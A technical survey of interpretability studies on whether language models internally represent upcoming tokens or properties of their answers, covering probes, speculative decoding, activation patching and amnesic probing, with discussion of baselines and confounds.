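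A decoder whose only inputs are the model's choice, the candidates and their states gets the same inputs in both worlds. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives the same answer in both. The correct answer is X in one world and Y in the other, so the decoder is right in at most one of them, and its accuracy is at most 0.5.

Guessing at random doesn't help. Suppose the decoder answers X with probability p and Y with probability q. These probabilities are the same in both worlds if its random numbers are independent of the world. Its expected accuracy is then p in one world and q in the other, which averages to (p + q)/2. This is at most 0.5 because p + q is at most 1. The average over many pairs is therefore also at most 0.5.

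A probe that reliably beats 0.5 must therefore use something beyond these inputs, which rules out the elimination strategy. The probe could still use the state just before the answer, which can reflect the rules that differ. Beating 0.5 wouldn't show that the model had explored the rejected path step by step, because the model could get the same information by working backwards from the rewards.

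### Chance when both answers must be right

Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds and to compare that share with 0.25. That is the correct chance level only if the two guesses are independent. Three decoders without any information about the correct order would score as follows:

| Behaviour | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy per world |
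|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same answer in both worlds** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **Independent guesses** | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| **Opposite answers in the two worlds** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A decoder that detects a difference between the worlds, but not what the difference means, could behave like the last row and be right in both worlds for half of the pairs. When Sion simulated such a decoder, the planned test gave a false positive every time.

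The revised test uses accuracy per world, which is 50% for all three. It also accounts for dependence between worlds by treating each family of related mazes as one unit. It subtracts 0.5 from each family's accuracy, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and counts how often their average is at least as high as the observed one. In simulations without information, the false-positive rate was 2.2% to 2.5%, against a target of 2.5%.

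### What the negative result leaves open

A near-chance score means little unless the probe can detect comparable information elsewhere. In the first run of the repaired design, the probe identified the first state on the chosen path with an accuracy of only 0.399, below the required 0.80, so Sion treated the result for the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe reached 0.886 on this check and 0.756 on the continuation of the chosen path. It scored 0.521 on the rejected path in the late condition (p = 0.18, 141 families).

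The model may still represent the path it rejects, despite this result. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect remains possible. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and didn't run one. The result also covers only one model, one kind of maze, one type of probe, and mazes in which the model chose correctly. A probe that can read the chosen path may still miss information about the rejected one if the model stores that information differently.

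Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the differing rules came before the places where the probe reads X and Y. The candidates' states could then differ between the worlds, so the bound of 0.5 no longer applied. The best control without the full combination of states reached 0.517, which suggests that the probe was combining the state before the answer with the candidates' states. Sion made this comparison after seeing the data, and it doesn't isolate what the state before the answer contributes.

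Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, report that models do preserve information about correct continuations they don't use. They compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and estimate the mutual information between codes by counting how often they occur together. They avoid probe accuracy because it mixes what the probe can learn with what the state holds. They compare the mutual information values only within an experiment, since the absolute numbers depend on the compression. Their finding doesn't directly conflict with Sion's, because the tasks and measures differ. Their method still needs a text baseline, since two codes can share information simply because both reflect the same prompt.

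## Measuring how many tokens ahead can be read

Sion's probes tested whether the model had represented one fact about a path. Other researchers have tried to recover the upcoming words themselves and measure how quickly the scores fall as the look-ahead distance grows. Predicting the next token, at distance 1, is the model's ordinary task, so the informative results start at distance 2.

### Four ways to read one state

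Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, started this line of work with GPT-J-6B, a left-to-right model with 28 layers. Their example prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". They take the hidden state at "in" after one layer and try to recover "York" (distance 2) and "City" (distance 3) from it. They compare four methods:

1. **A linear map to the vocabulary.** A linear probe turns the 4,096 numbers in the state into a score for each of the model's 50,400 tokens. Each layer and distance has its own probe.
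2. **A linear map to a later state.** The probe predicts the final-layer state at "New". The model's own output layer then turns this predicted state into token probabilities, and "York" should come out on top.
3. **A fixed prompt.** The model runs on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". Pal and colleagues replace the state at the last token with the state from "in", at the same layer, and let the run continue. If the model now writes "New York City", the information must have come from the moved state.
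4. **A learned prompt.** This works like the third method, but the prompt consists of ten vectors trained to make the output match that of the original run. The model's weights stay fixed.

The learned prompt has about 41,000 trainable parameters, while the map to a later state has 17 million and the map to the vocabulary has 206 million. The prompt is still the most expressive of the four, because the model's remaining layers do the decoding.

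The 1,000 test positions came from the Pile, a large text collection that was also GPT-J's training data. At distance 2, the best learned prompt recovered the right token more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a bigram baseline. The results at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, can be averaged from the paper's separate scores for short and long tokens:

| Method | Accuracy at distance 2, layer 14 |
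|---|---|
| **Linear map to the vocabulary** | 25% |
| **Linear map to a later state** | 25% |
| **Fixed prompt** | 20% |
| **Learned prompt** | 49% |

Accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. Names that span several tokens were no easier to predict than other text. For these names, the learned prompt's accuracy was 44% at distance 2, 42% at distance 3 and 37% at distance 4, the furthest distance Pal and colleagues tested.

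They also decoded every state in the prompt "Marty McFly from". At "from", the state after layer 25 decodes to "Back to the Future". At the end of "Marty", the states at several layers decode to "McDonough", a reasonable guess from the prefix, though the prompt continues with "McFly".

### What the 48% measures

The target in these tests is GPT-J's own greedy output, so the 48% measures agreement with what the model generates, not with the original text.

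Pal and colleagues also kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favours predictable text, where the learned prompt was much more accurate. When the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, the learned prompt recovered the following token 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 57% for probabilities of 30–60%, 77% for 60–90%, and 95% above that.

An invented example shows how much the selection could matter. Suppose each of the four groups contains a quarter of all positions, and the model's next token is correct 15%, 45%, 75% and 95% of the time, respectively. Without selection, the average accuracy at distance 2 would be 64%. Keeping only the positions where that token is correct removes most of the first group and little of the last, which raises the average to 77%.

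In the formula for both prompt methods, the run receives the moved state and then the original tokens up to the target. To predict "York", it therefore gets "New" as well as the state from "in", and a language model would often predict "York" after "New" without any moved state. The linear maps don't receive the tokens in between, which may account for some of the gap between 25% and 49%. A good control would keep the learned prompt and the token "New" but move in a state from an unrelated text.

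Some of the continuations may be passages that GPT-J had memorised from the Pile. This could make the readings unrepresentative of new text, though it wouldn't make them wrong.

### Linear probes on ordinary text

*Where's the Plan?* measured look-ahead in newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The models continued 1,200 texts from the Pile with greedy decoding, and linear probes predicted the generated tokens from single hidden states. Top-five accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at distance 8 it was no better than the word-frequency baseline at any layer. Top-one accuracy followed the same pattern.

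The paper uses this result as a negative control for its experiments on rhyming couplets, where a rhyme word about eight tokens ahead was much easier to recover. It concludes that hidden states don't generally hold this kind of information about distant tokens.

The data support a narrower conclusion, because the probes had very little training data for their size. A linear map from a Gemma-3-27B state to its vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights. The 200 test texts supplied about 21,000 positions, so the 1,000 training texts probably supplied about 105,000. The vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so most of them can't have appeared as targets. A state could therefore contain information about a rare word that such a probe never learned to read.

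The reported error bars, about half a percentage point either way, are calculated as if all 21,000 positions were independent. Each text contributes about 105 positions, and if the correlation between positions in the same text were 0.05, the true error bars would be about 2.5 times as wide. The decline with distance would still be trustworthy, but the finding of "no better than the baseline" would be a little less precise.

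### Comparing compressed states

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried probes on a model they had trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. The probes were neural networks that read the hidden states of the whole prefix. Probes that predicted tokens clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and probes that predicted later hidden states had similar errors at every distance. The researchers call the results inconclusive because both the inputs and the predicted states were very large.

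Another objection is that a probe's loss depends on how variable the target is. A target that is always zero is trivial to predict, even though no input holds any information about it. This is a good reason not to compare raw losses across distances. It is a weaker objection to comparing a probe with a baseline, because a baseline that ignores the input would also predict the constant target perfectly.

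Their alternative has four steps:

1. Take the hidden states at every prefix position and every layer except the last, and compress them into one of 256 codes. The compressor is a VQ-VAE, a network that summarises its input as a vector, replaces this with the nearest vector on a learned list, and tries to reconstruct the input from it.
2. Compress the final-layer state that predicts each generated token into one of 64 codes, using a second VQ-VAE.
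3. Count how often each prefix code a occurs with each later code b, and compute the mutual information: I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].
4. Divide by the highest value in the same experiment.

The resulting curve falls faster than an accuracy curve would. Suppose there are two equally common prefix codes and two equally common later codes. If the prefix code predicts the later code correctly 80% of the time at distance 2 and 60% of the time at distance 5, the mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.03 bits. The normalised value at distance 5 is about a tenth of its value at distance 2, although accuracy is still ten percentage points above chance.

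To test the method, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built artificial data with known mutual information. The codes ranked the cases correctly at every codebook size, even when 16 unrelated texts shared each label.

However, the compression is severe. In one task the prefix states consist of 591,360 numbers on average, which are together reduced to a single code out of 256. The typical reconstruction error is 75% as large as the states in that task and 47% as large for the grammar. Anything the codes lose can't show up in the result. The method also describes a whole data set, so it can't show what the model had computed for a particular prompt.

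Counting pairs also biases the estimate upward. With 256 and 64 codes and 100,000 samples, even unrelated codes would appear to share about 0.12 bits, which could be mistaken for a long horizon. The paper's appendix gives the correction with the wrong sign, but its samples were so large that the correction made almost no difference. With less data, it would help to also shuffle the pairs and measure how much shared information remains.

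### Grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the method to 12-layer models, training a separate model on each task. In the grammar, local rules largely determine which symbol can follow. The prefix code shared the most information with the state that predicts the next token, and by distance 11 the shared information had fallen to about a fifth.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model writes a path from node 1 to node 2. On short paths, with two nodes in between, the prefix code held more information about the second of these than about the first. On longer paths, with four in between, the amount of information stayed fairly high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal.

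How the graphs are built allows a simpler explanation. Node 2 always has exactly two neighbours, one on each of two correct paths. In the short task, node 1 has at least four, because two decoy paths also start there. A summary that contains only node 2's neighbours narrows the second intermediate node to two candidates without any search through the graph. A text-only baseline for each position would show how much of the pattern comes from this clue.

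The same clue affects their result on the unused correct path. For models trained on next-token prediction, the prefix code held 7.6 times as much information about that path as about a decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. Some of this difference could also come from the arrangement of the graph, because only the correct paths pass through a neighbour of node 2.

Even so, the contrast between the tasks is a reason not to quote a single horizon for a model, because how far ahead the prefix is informative depends on where the constraints fall in the text.

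### Reading ahead to generate faster

Recovering several tokens at once is useful for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts some tokens and the model checks them all in a single pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from its own prediction. Every pass also yields one token that the model predicts in the normal way. If one token is drafted per pass and each pass yields 1.4 tokens on average, the draft was right 40% of the time.

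*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a completely frozen model. Its method, ESP, adds a placeholder to the end of the text and sets the placeholder's vector to the average of the prompt's word vectors. The placeholder takes the next token's position, so the model's prediction there is for the token after that, at distance 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the published averages imply that the right token was among the top 4 candidates 42% of the time, the top 14 about 62% and the top 29 about 73%.

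ESP made generation 1.22 to 1.48 times as fast in the main tests. Increasing the number of placeholders from one to three lowered the average gain from 1.73 to 1.57 tokens per pass, partly because the same computing budget then allowed fewer candidates at each position.

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, get much further by training small adapters that are active only at the placeholders. The original weights of the model, an 8-billion-weight relative of Llama 3, stay frozen. Samragh and colleagues report the average gain for one to eight placeholders. The increase with each extra placeholder is roughly the probability that all drafts up to that distance are right:

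| Test | Up to distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code (HumanEval)** | 86% | 77% | 57% | 21% |
| **Maths (GSM8K)** | 84% | 74% | 54% | 27% |
| **Chat (AlpacaEval)** | 61% | 36% | 13% | 3% |
| **Factual questions (PopQA)** | 48% | 21% | 5% | under 1% |

Even the smallest possible adapters gave a reasonable speedup. Samragh and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model already encodes substantial information about later tokens.

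The most recent methods are faster still. In *DFlash*, Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) train a separate five-layer network that reads states from five layers of a frozen model and drafts up to 15 tokens in parallel. With Qwen3-4B on maths problems, it gained 6.5 to 7.8 tokens per pass and made generation five to six times as fast. A similar network without access to the states made generation only two to three times as fast. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) reports speedups of up to 7.5 times for models that run the same layers repeatedly, also using small trained adapters.

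These results don't show that one hidden state holds eight upcoming tokens. A placeholder adds a new position, where the model runs all its layers again and attends to the whole prefix. The model may have just computed the prediction there, without any earlier state having contained it. The network in *DFlash* also reads the states of the entire prefix. Those states clearly help it, but they might do so by supplying a good interpretation of the text so far, from which the network works out the later tokens itself.

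*Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) points out that one pass of a parallel drafter gives a separate distribution for each position. Suppose a text continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each half the time. The two distributions can both be exactly right, but multiplying them gives "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter. Probes trained separately for each distance have the same limitation, so high scores at distances 2 and 3 don't imply that the state specifies a phrase.

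### Comparing the figures

| Study | What the predictor reads | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pal and colleagues** | one state, plus the tokens in between | model's greedy output, after a correct next token | 48% at distance 2 |
| ***Where's the Plan?*** | one state | model's greedy output | top-5 accuracy at baseline by distance 8 |
| **Ustaomeroglu and colleagues** | compressed states of the whole prefix | compressed later states | a fifth of the peak by distance 11 (grammar) |
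| **Goel and colleagues** | whole prefix, through a placeholder | model's greedy output | 42% in the top 4 at distance 2 |
| **Samragh and colleagues** | whole prefix, through placeholders and adapters | model's own output | 48–86% at distance 2 |

Few of the results in this table contradict each other. Pal and colleagues stopped at distance 4, so their 48% doesn't conflict with a failure at distance 8. The learned prompt was also tested on easier cases and had a much stronger decoder than the linear probes. The speed methods use more of the prefix than either, and their scores differ more between code and factual questions than the scores of many studies differ from one another.

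What the table lacks is an estimate of how well the model could predict a later token if it used everything it had. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, calculate one for distance 2. They run the model once for each plausible next token y and average the predictions that follow, weighted by the probability of y:

p(second token | P) = Σ p(y | P) × p(second token | P, y)

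Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.8 after "located in", and "York" a probability of 0.95 after "New". If no other next token leads to "York", the probability of "York" at distance 2 is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The amount of computation grows so quickly with distance that the calculation is practical only for the first few tokens.

Mehra and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation with four Pythia models. The token from the reference translation was among the top five predictions 68–78% of the time. When they instead froze each model and trained a copy of its last layer to predict the second token directly from the states below it, the figure was only 50–61%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the models in the first test had been lightly trained on translation, but it suggests that a model can compute considerably more about the second token than a single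 extra layer can read from its states.

They also found that the middle layers of larger models already come close to the final next-token prediction, and they suggest that these models discard information about later tokens early on. Scores rose to 59–66% when they let the extra layer read a mixture of all layers and trained the model along with it. This fits the middle-layer peak in *Future Lens*. Keeping such information in the final state is of little use, since later positions attend to the states in the layers below it.

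For a new measurement, the averaged prediction is useful alongside the bigram baseline at distance 2. If a probe scores well below the averaged prediction, the model could predict the token but the probe couldn't read it from the state. If both score low, the text itself may be hard to predict. The two need to be compared at the same positions and on the same target. A study that plots several distances should also use the same positions at every distance, because otherwise a fall in the curve may come from a change in the test cases.

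## Reading properties of a whole answer before it is written

A probe that fails to predict the exact token eight places ahead can still predict a property of the whole answer, such as its length. Researchers have trained probes to predict such properties from the hidden state at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything. But many properties of an answer follow from the prompt. Almost any model gives a long answer when asked to list fifty countries, so a probe that beats chance may only have detected what the prompt asked for.

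### Six properties of an answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested six properties with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights and the four base models behind them:

| Property | What the prompt asks for | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | a reply to an instruction | number of tokens |
| **Reasoning steps** | a step-by-step solution to a maths problem | number of steps |
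| **Story choice** | a sentence that adds an animal to a story | which of four animals |
| **Final answer** | a short explanation, then one of five options | which option |
| **Correctness** | an analysis, then an option, on hard questions | right or wrong |
| **Factual consistency** | a comment on a statement, then agreement or doubt | whether the stance fits the facts |

The models answered with greedy decoding. The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer, and Dong and colleagues searched for the best model layer and probe size for each task. They dropped answers that named the animal or option at the start, because a probe could have succeeded on those by predicting just the next token.

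For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. In the other four tasks, which had balanced labels, the probes beat random guessing. The paper presents its scores as charts, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) repeated the story task with one of the same models, Llama-3-8B, and its probes reached a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. With four animals to choose from, a probe without any information would score at most 0.25 on average.

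Random guessing is a weak baseline for this task because the prompt includes the first sentence of the story, and a sentence about a pond makes a frog more likely than a parrot. A text classifier trained on those first sentences would show how much of the probe's accuracy could come from such clues.

Some of the probed states also come from partway through the answer. To get more data, Dong and colleagues cut answers off at random points before the revealing word and saved the state at the cut. If the answer so far is "a chatty", the state can contain information from those words that helps predict "parrot". These earlier words probably don't explain the whole result, because when Dong and colleagues scored positions separately for story choice and correctness, accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

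### Length against better baselines

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, compared a length probe with more demanding baselines. Their probe is linear and reads the states of all layers at the last prompt token. They score it by its average error in tokens. The simplest baseline always guesses the median length, since no other fixed guess has a lower average error. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the results were:

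| Predictor | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| **Median length of all answers** | 58.7 |
| **Prompt length** | 52.4 |
| **Word counts** | 52.0 |
| **Prompt length and word counts** | 50.5 |
| **Linear probe** | 42.3 |
| **Median of nine other answers to the same prompt** | 34.8 |

The probe improves on the constant guess by 16.4 tokens and the text features by 8.2, so very simple facts about the prompt are enough to get about half of the probe's gain.

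The last row estimates the lowest error any predictor could reach from the prompt alone. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, and the answers varied in length. All ten start from the same hidden state, so a probe on that state can't predict the differences between them. Guessing each answer's length from the median of the other nine was still off by 34.8 tokens. The true limit is a little lower, because nine answers give only a rough median. By this estimate, the probe achieved 69% of the possible gain and the text features 34%.

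Across three models and five sets of ordinary questions, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's error. Merzouk and colleagues ran the text baseline only for Llama on GSM8K, so the probe's advantage over predicting from the prompt's wording is unknown for the other combinations of model and question set. They also left out answers that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed about 15% of Llama's answers to competition maths problems and more than 30% of its answers to a set of long reasoning problems.

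A second probe reads the state at every token of the answer and predicts how many tokens remain. Its baseline takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. For Llama on GSM8K, the baseline was off by 44.0 tokens on average and the second probe by 36.6. The probe's average error was lower by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and data set, so states partway through an answer often hold newer information about its length.

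With Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to revise its reasoning, and fell by about one at comparison tokens. But the comparison tokens were other words, so the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text.

### Whether code will work, and what AUC measures

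In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and probed the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The first attempt passed on 178 tasks (40.1%), so always predicting "fail" would be 59.9% accurate.

Di Cicco reports the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in earlier sections. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing task gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half.

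Suppose a predictor gives three passing tasks scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failing tasks scores of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs of a passing and a failing task. The passing task has the higher score in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A predictor that gives every task the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however many tasks pass.

The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor given only the prompt's length. Di Cicco also tested the probe with the linear effect of prompt length removed from the states. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a state, Di Cicco used a linear regression on the training tasks to estimate how the number changes with prompt length, then subtracted this estimate before training the probe. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842.

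The stated margin of ±0.008 for the main result comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new sample of 444 tasks, a margin of about ±0.035 would be more realistic. The gap to the prompt-length baseline is still far too large to be due to chance.

Besides prompt length, a task's difficulty tier (easy, medium or hard) might predict success, but Di Cicco doesn't test how well the tier does so alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* included a comparable label, the question's category, in its baseline. Success rates in the three categories were 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, and the small gain from hidden states mentioned earlier was over this baseline.

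### The content of the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph instead of a label. They used the states of Llama-3.2-3B at the line break before the paragraph. One method copies these states into a run of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and lets it write. The other uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector, from which a separate decoder produces text. To score the result, an embedding model turns the recovered and actual paragraphs into vectors and compares their directions:

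| Text compared with the actual paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| **Written from an empty prompt** | 0.20 |
| **Written from the copied states** | 0.43 |
| **Written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens** | 0.50 |
| **Decoded through the linear map** | 0.55 |
| **Written again from the full context** | 0.82 |

The states therefore provided about as much information as the first five tokens of the paragraph, and that information was mostly about the subject. A language model judge placed 76% of the linear map's paragraphs in at least a related subject area, but found moderately detailed agreement in only 3%. The copied states did worse on subject (43%) but better on detail (15%).

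The 0.20 baseline uses no information about the document's subject. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, so a guess based on the previous paragraph might score much higher, but the study does not include such a baseline.

Pochinkov and colleagues also used the state right after the prompt to predict an outline of the entire answer. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal detail. In another experiment, with Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics, text recovered just before the line break between paragraphs had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph's topic, compared with 0.48 at the line break. Most of what could be recovered about the new paragraph appeared when the model was about to start it.

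### Planning as decodability

Dong and colleagues describe their results as planning and state their criterion: "If probing yields non-trivial predictions, we conclude that the LLM exhibits response planning." In a summary for general readers, they write that AI systems "create secret blueprints before they start writing".

Dong and colleagues give several arguments for this reading. Small probes are enough, since scores level off at 128 hidden units or fewer. Probes trained on one data set still work on another, such as a different collection of maths problems. The information builds up through the layers instead of being present in the initial word vectors. The probes also predict the answer's length much better than the models do when asked to estimate it. These findings make it unlikely that the results are a quirk of one data set, but we would also expect all of them if the probes were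 picking up the prompt's difficulty or topic. They leave open whether the representations influence the answer.

Pochinkov and colleagues also define planning by what can be decoded, and they say that this definition doesn't specify the mechanism. They warn that a complex probe could infer a plan that the model doesn't have. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses its length estimate.

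Hanna and Ameisen object to the definition itself. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, because it only has to add two each time, yet a probe could probably recover many of the coming numbers. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

One of Merzouk and colleagues' data sets is close to this example. The model has to count down from a given number to zero, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. For Llama, the probe at the end of the prompt was off by 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for a constant guess. But when they trained the tokens-remaining probe on countdowns and tested it on GSM8K, its error was 87.8 tokens, worse than the 70.2 for a constant guess. The probe had probably learned to read off a number, which is little help in predicting the length of a maths solution.

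### Swapping the state at the end of the prompt

In Appendix G of their paper, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the state that reveals the animal in a story also determines it. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked each model to continue with one sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the stories with the four most common animals. They probed the Qwen3 family as well as the Llama model. The 8B and 32B versions scored close to 0.6, and the others scored below 0.5.

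They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal and used activation patching. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced the state at its last token with the state from the second prompt, at every layer, and then let the model write the story. If the last token's state determined the choice of animal, the story should now feature the second prompt's animal.

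That happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. The rate was highest for Llama-3-8B, the only one of them from the original study. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases, and some of those changes may only reflect the disruption.

This is strong evidence that the last prompt token alone doesn't hold the choice of animal, because the swap replaced everything the model had computed there. It is weaker evidence that the model made no early choice at all, because later tokens can still attend to the rest of the first prompt, and the model can recover "fox" from the states there if they also favour a fox. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might need changing at once. They add that the sentences leading up to the animal were generic. In one example, the model wrote "a small, curious fox", where many other animals would have fitted. They didn't test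 the other five properties.

### Hard problems and long answers

Suppose a test contains 1,000 maths problems, half easy and half hard. Answers to the easy ones have 100 or 200 tokens, equally often, and answers to the hard ones have 300 or 400. The state at the end of the prompt encodes whether the problem is hard, but contains no other information about the answer's length.

A probe can predict answer length well by reading only the problem's difficulty. In a hypothetical dataset, easy problems get answers of 100 or 200 tokens and hard ones get 300 or 400, with all four lengths equally common. A constant guess of 250 tokens is off by 100 on average. A probe that predicts 150 for easy problems and 350 for hard ones is always off by 50, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the true lengths. But if nothing in the hidden state distinguishes a 100-token answer from a 200-token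 one, the length is not yet determined. Difficulty could plausibly play this role in real models, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) trains linear probes on the last prompt token to predict it.

A first check is to sample several answers to each prompt. If the length were already determined by the end of the prompt, these answers would have similar lengths. In Merzouk and colleagues' GSM8K data, the typical deviation was 34.8 tokens among answers to the same prompt and 58.7 among answers to all prompts, so the prompt left much of the length undetermined. Greedy decoding hides this variation. Dong and colleagues used it, so in their study the prompt fixes every length exactly, whether or not the model represents that length in advance.

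Comparing answers to the same problem is a control that separates difficulty from an answer length that is already settled. Difficulty is then constant, so a probe that detects only difficulty scores at chance. The probe has to read states from after the answer has begun, because all the answers share the state at the end of the prompt.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran this control for correctness. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem, the overall AUC splits into two parts:

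AUC = λ × AUC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUC(different problems)

A predictor that uses only the problem gives every answer to that problem the same score, so its same-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. With one answer per problem, as in Di Cicco's study, λ is zero and the AUC measures only how well the probe ranks different problems. Ranking problems well can be enough for a high AUC. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers succeeded from the success rate of other answers to the same problem, and reached an AUC of 0.873 without using the question or the answer itself.

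Bulut trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answers to 128 maths problems would be correct, using the states of the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 overall but 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did no better at four tokens and reached only 0.556 at 32. Probes trained separately on individual problems predicted failures well from the start in three cases. In two of these, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning. Early states can therefore sometimes reveal what kind of answer is coming, but this explains little of the overall score.

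Neither Dong and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues ran the same-problem comparison for length. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) approached the question by varying the task. They predicted the length of a model's reasoning from its first few states. The predictions were good when the model had to decide whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times, where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, but poor when it had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, where the length depends on a path the model had not yet traced. Predictions were also unreliable for most other tasks.

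Changing the state directly doesn't settle the question either. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama by adding their probe's direction to its states as it generated answers. The average GSM8K answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and strength of the addition, compared with 227 without steering. They didn't test random directions for comparison. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that a direction's size affects the number of reasoning tokens. But strengthening a direction that represents difficulty would lengthen answers too, if the model writes more for problems it represents as harder.

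Merzouk and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt, which would be enough to test whether a probe can predict differences in length between answers to the same problem. An experimenter could save the hidden state at the tenth token of each answer, for example, use a probe to predict how many tokens remain, and score it only on how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. The test would also need a baseline that predicts length from the text of those first ten tokens, because an answer that opens with "Step 1" will probably be longer than one that opens with the result.

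## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe finds information the model doesn't use as easily as information the model depends on. Some experiments show this by training a network on a task where the probed property is useless. Others change the hidden states of a trained model and observe its output.

### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For training, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so the networks couldn't use tense to choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

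Probes then had to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where chance was 50%. For a network that averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two tense scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still well above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They put the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, and a probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

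This design is hard to apply to a language model, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some token. Removing the property after training is more practical.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT this way:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the final-layer states.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses from every state.
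3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to BERT's output layer and measure how well it still predicts words.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode, so a control deletes equally many random ones. The results in per cent were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
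|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech** | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| **Names** | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| **End of a phrase** | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes easily found phrase boundaries, for which always guessing the most common label would have scored only about 59%, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. BERT predicted words so accurately in this test because it could attend to the word it had to predict. When a mask token replaced that word, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing phrase-boundary information lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

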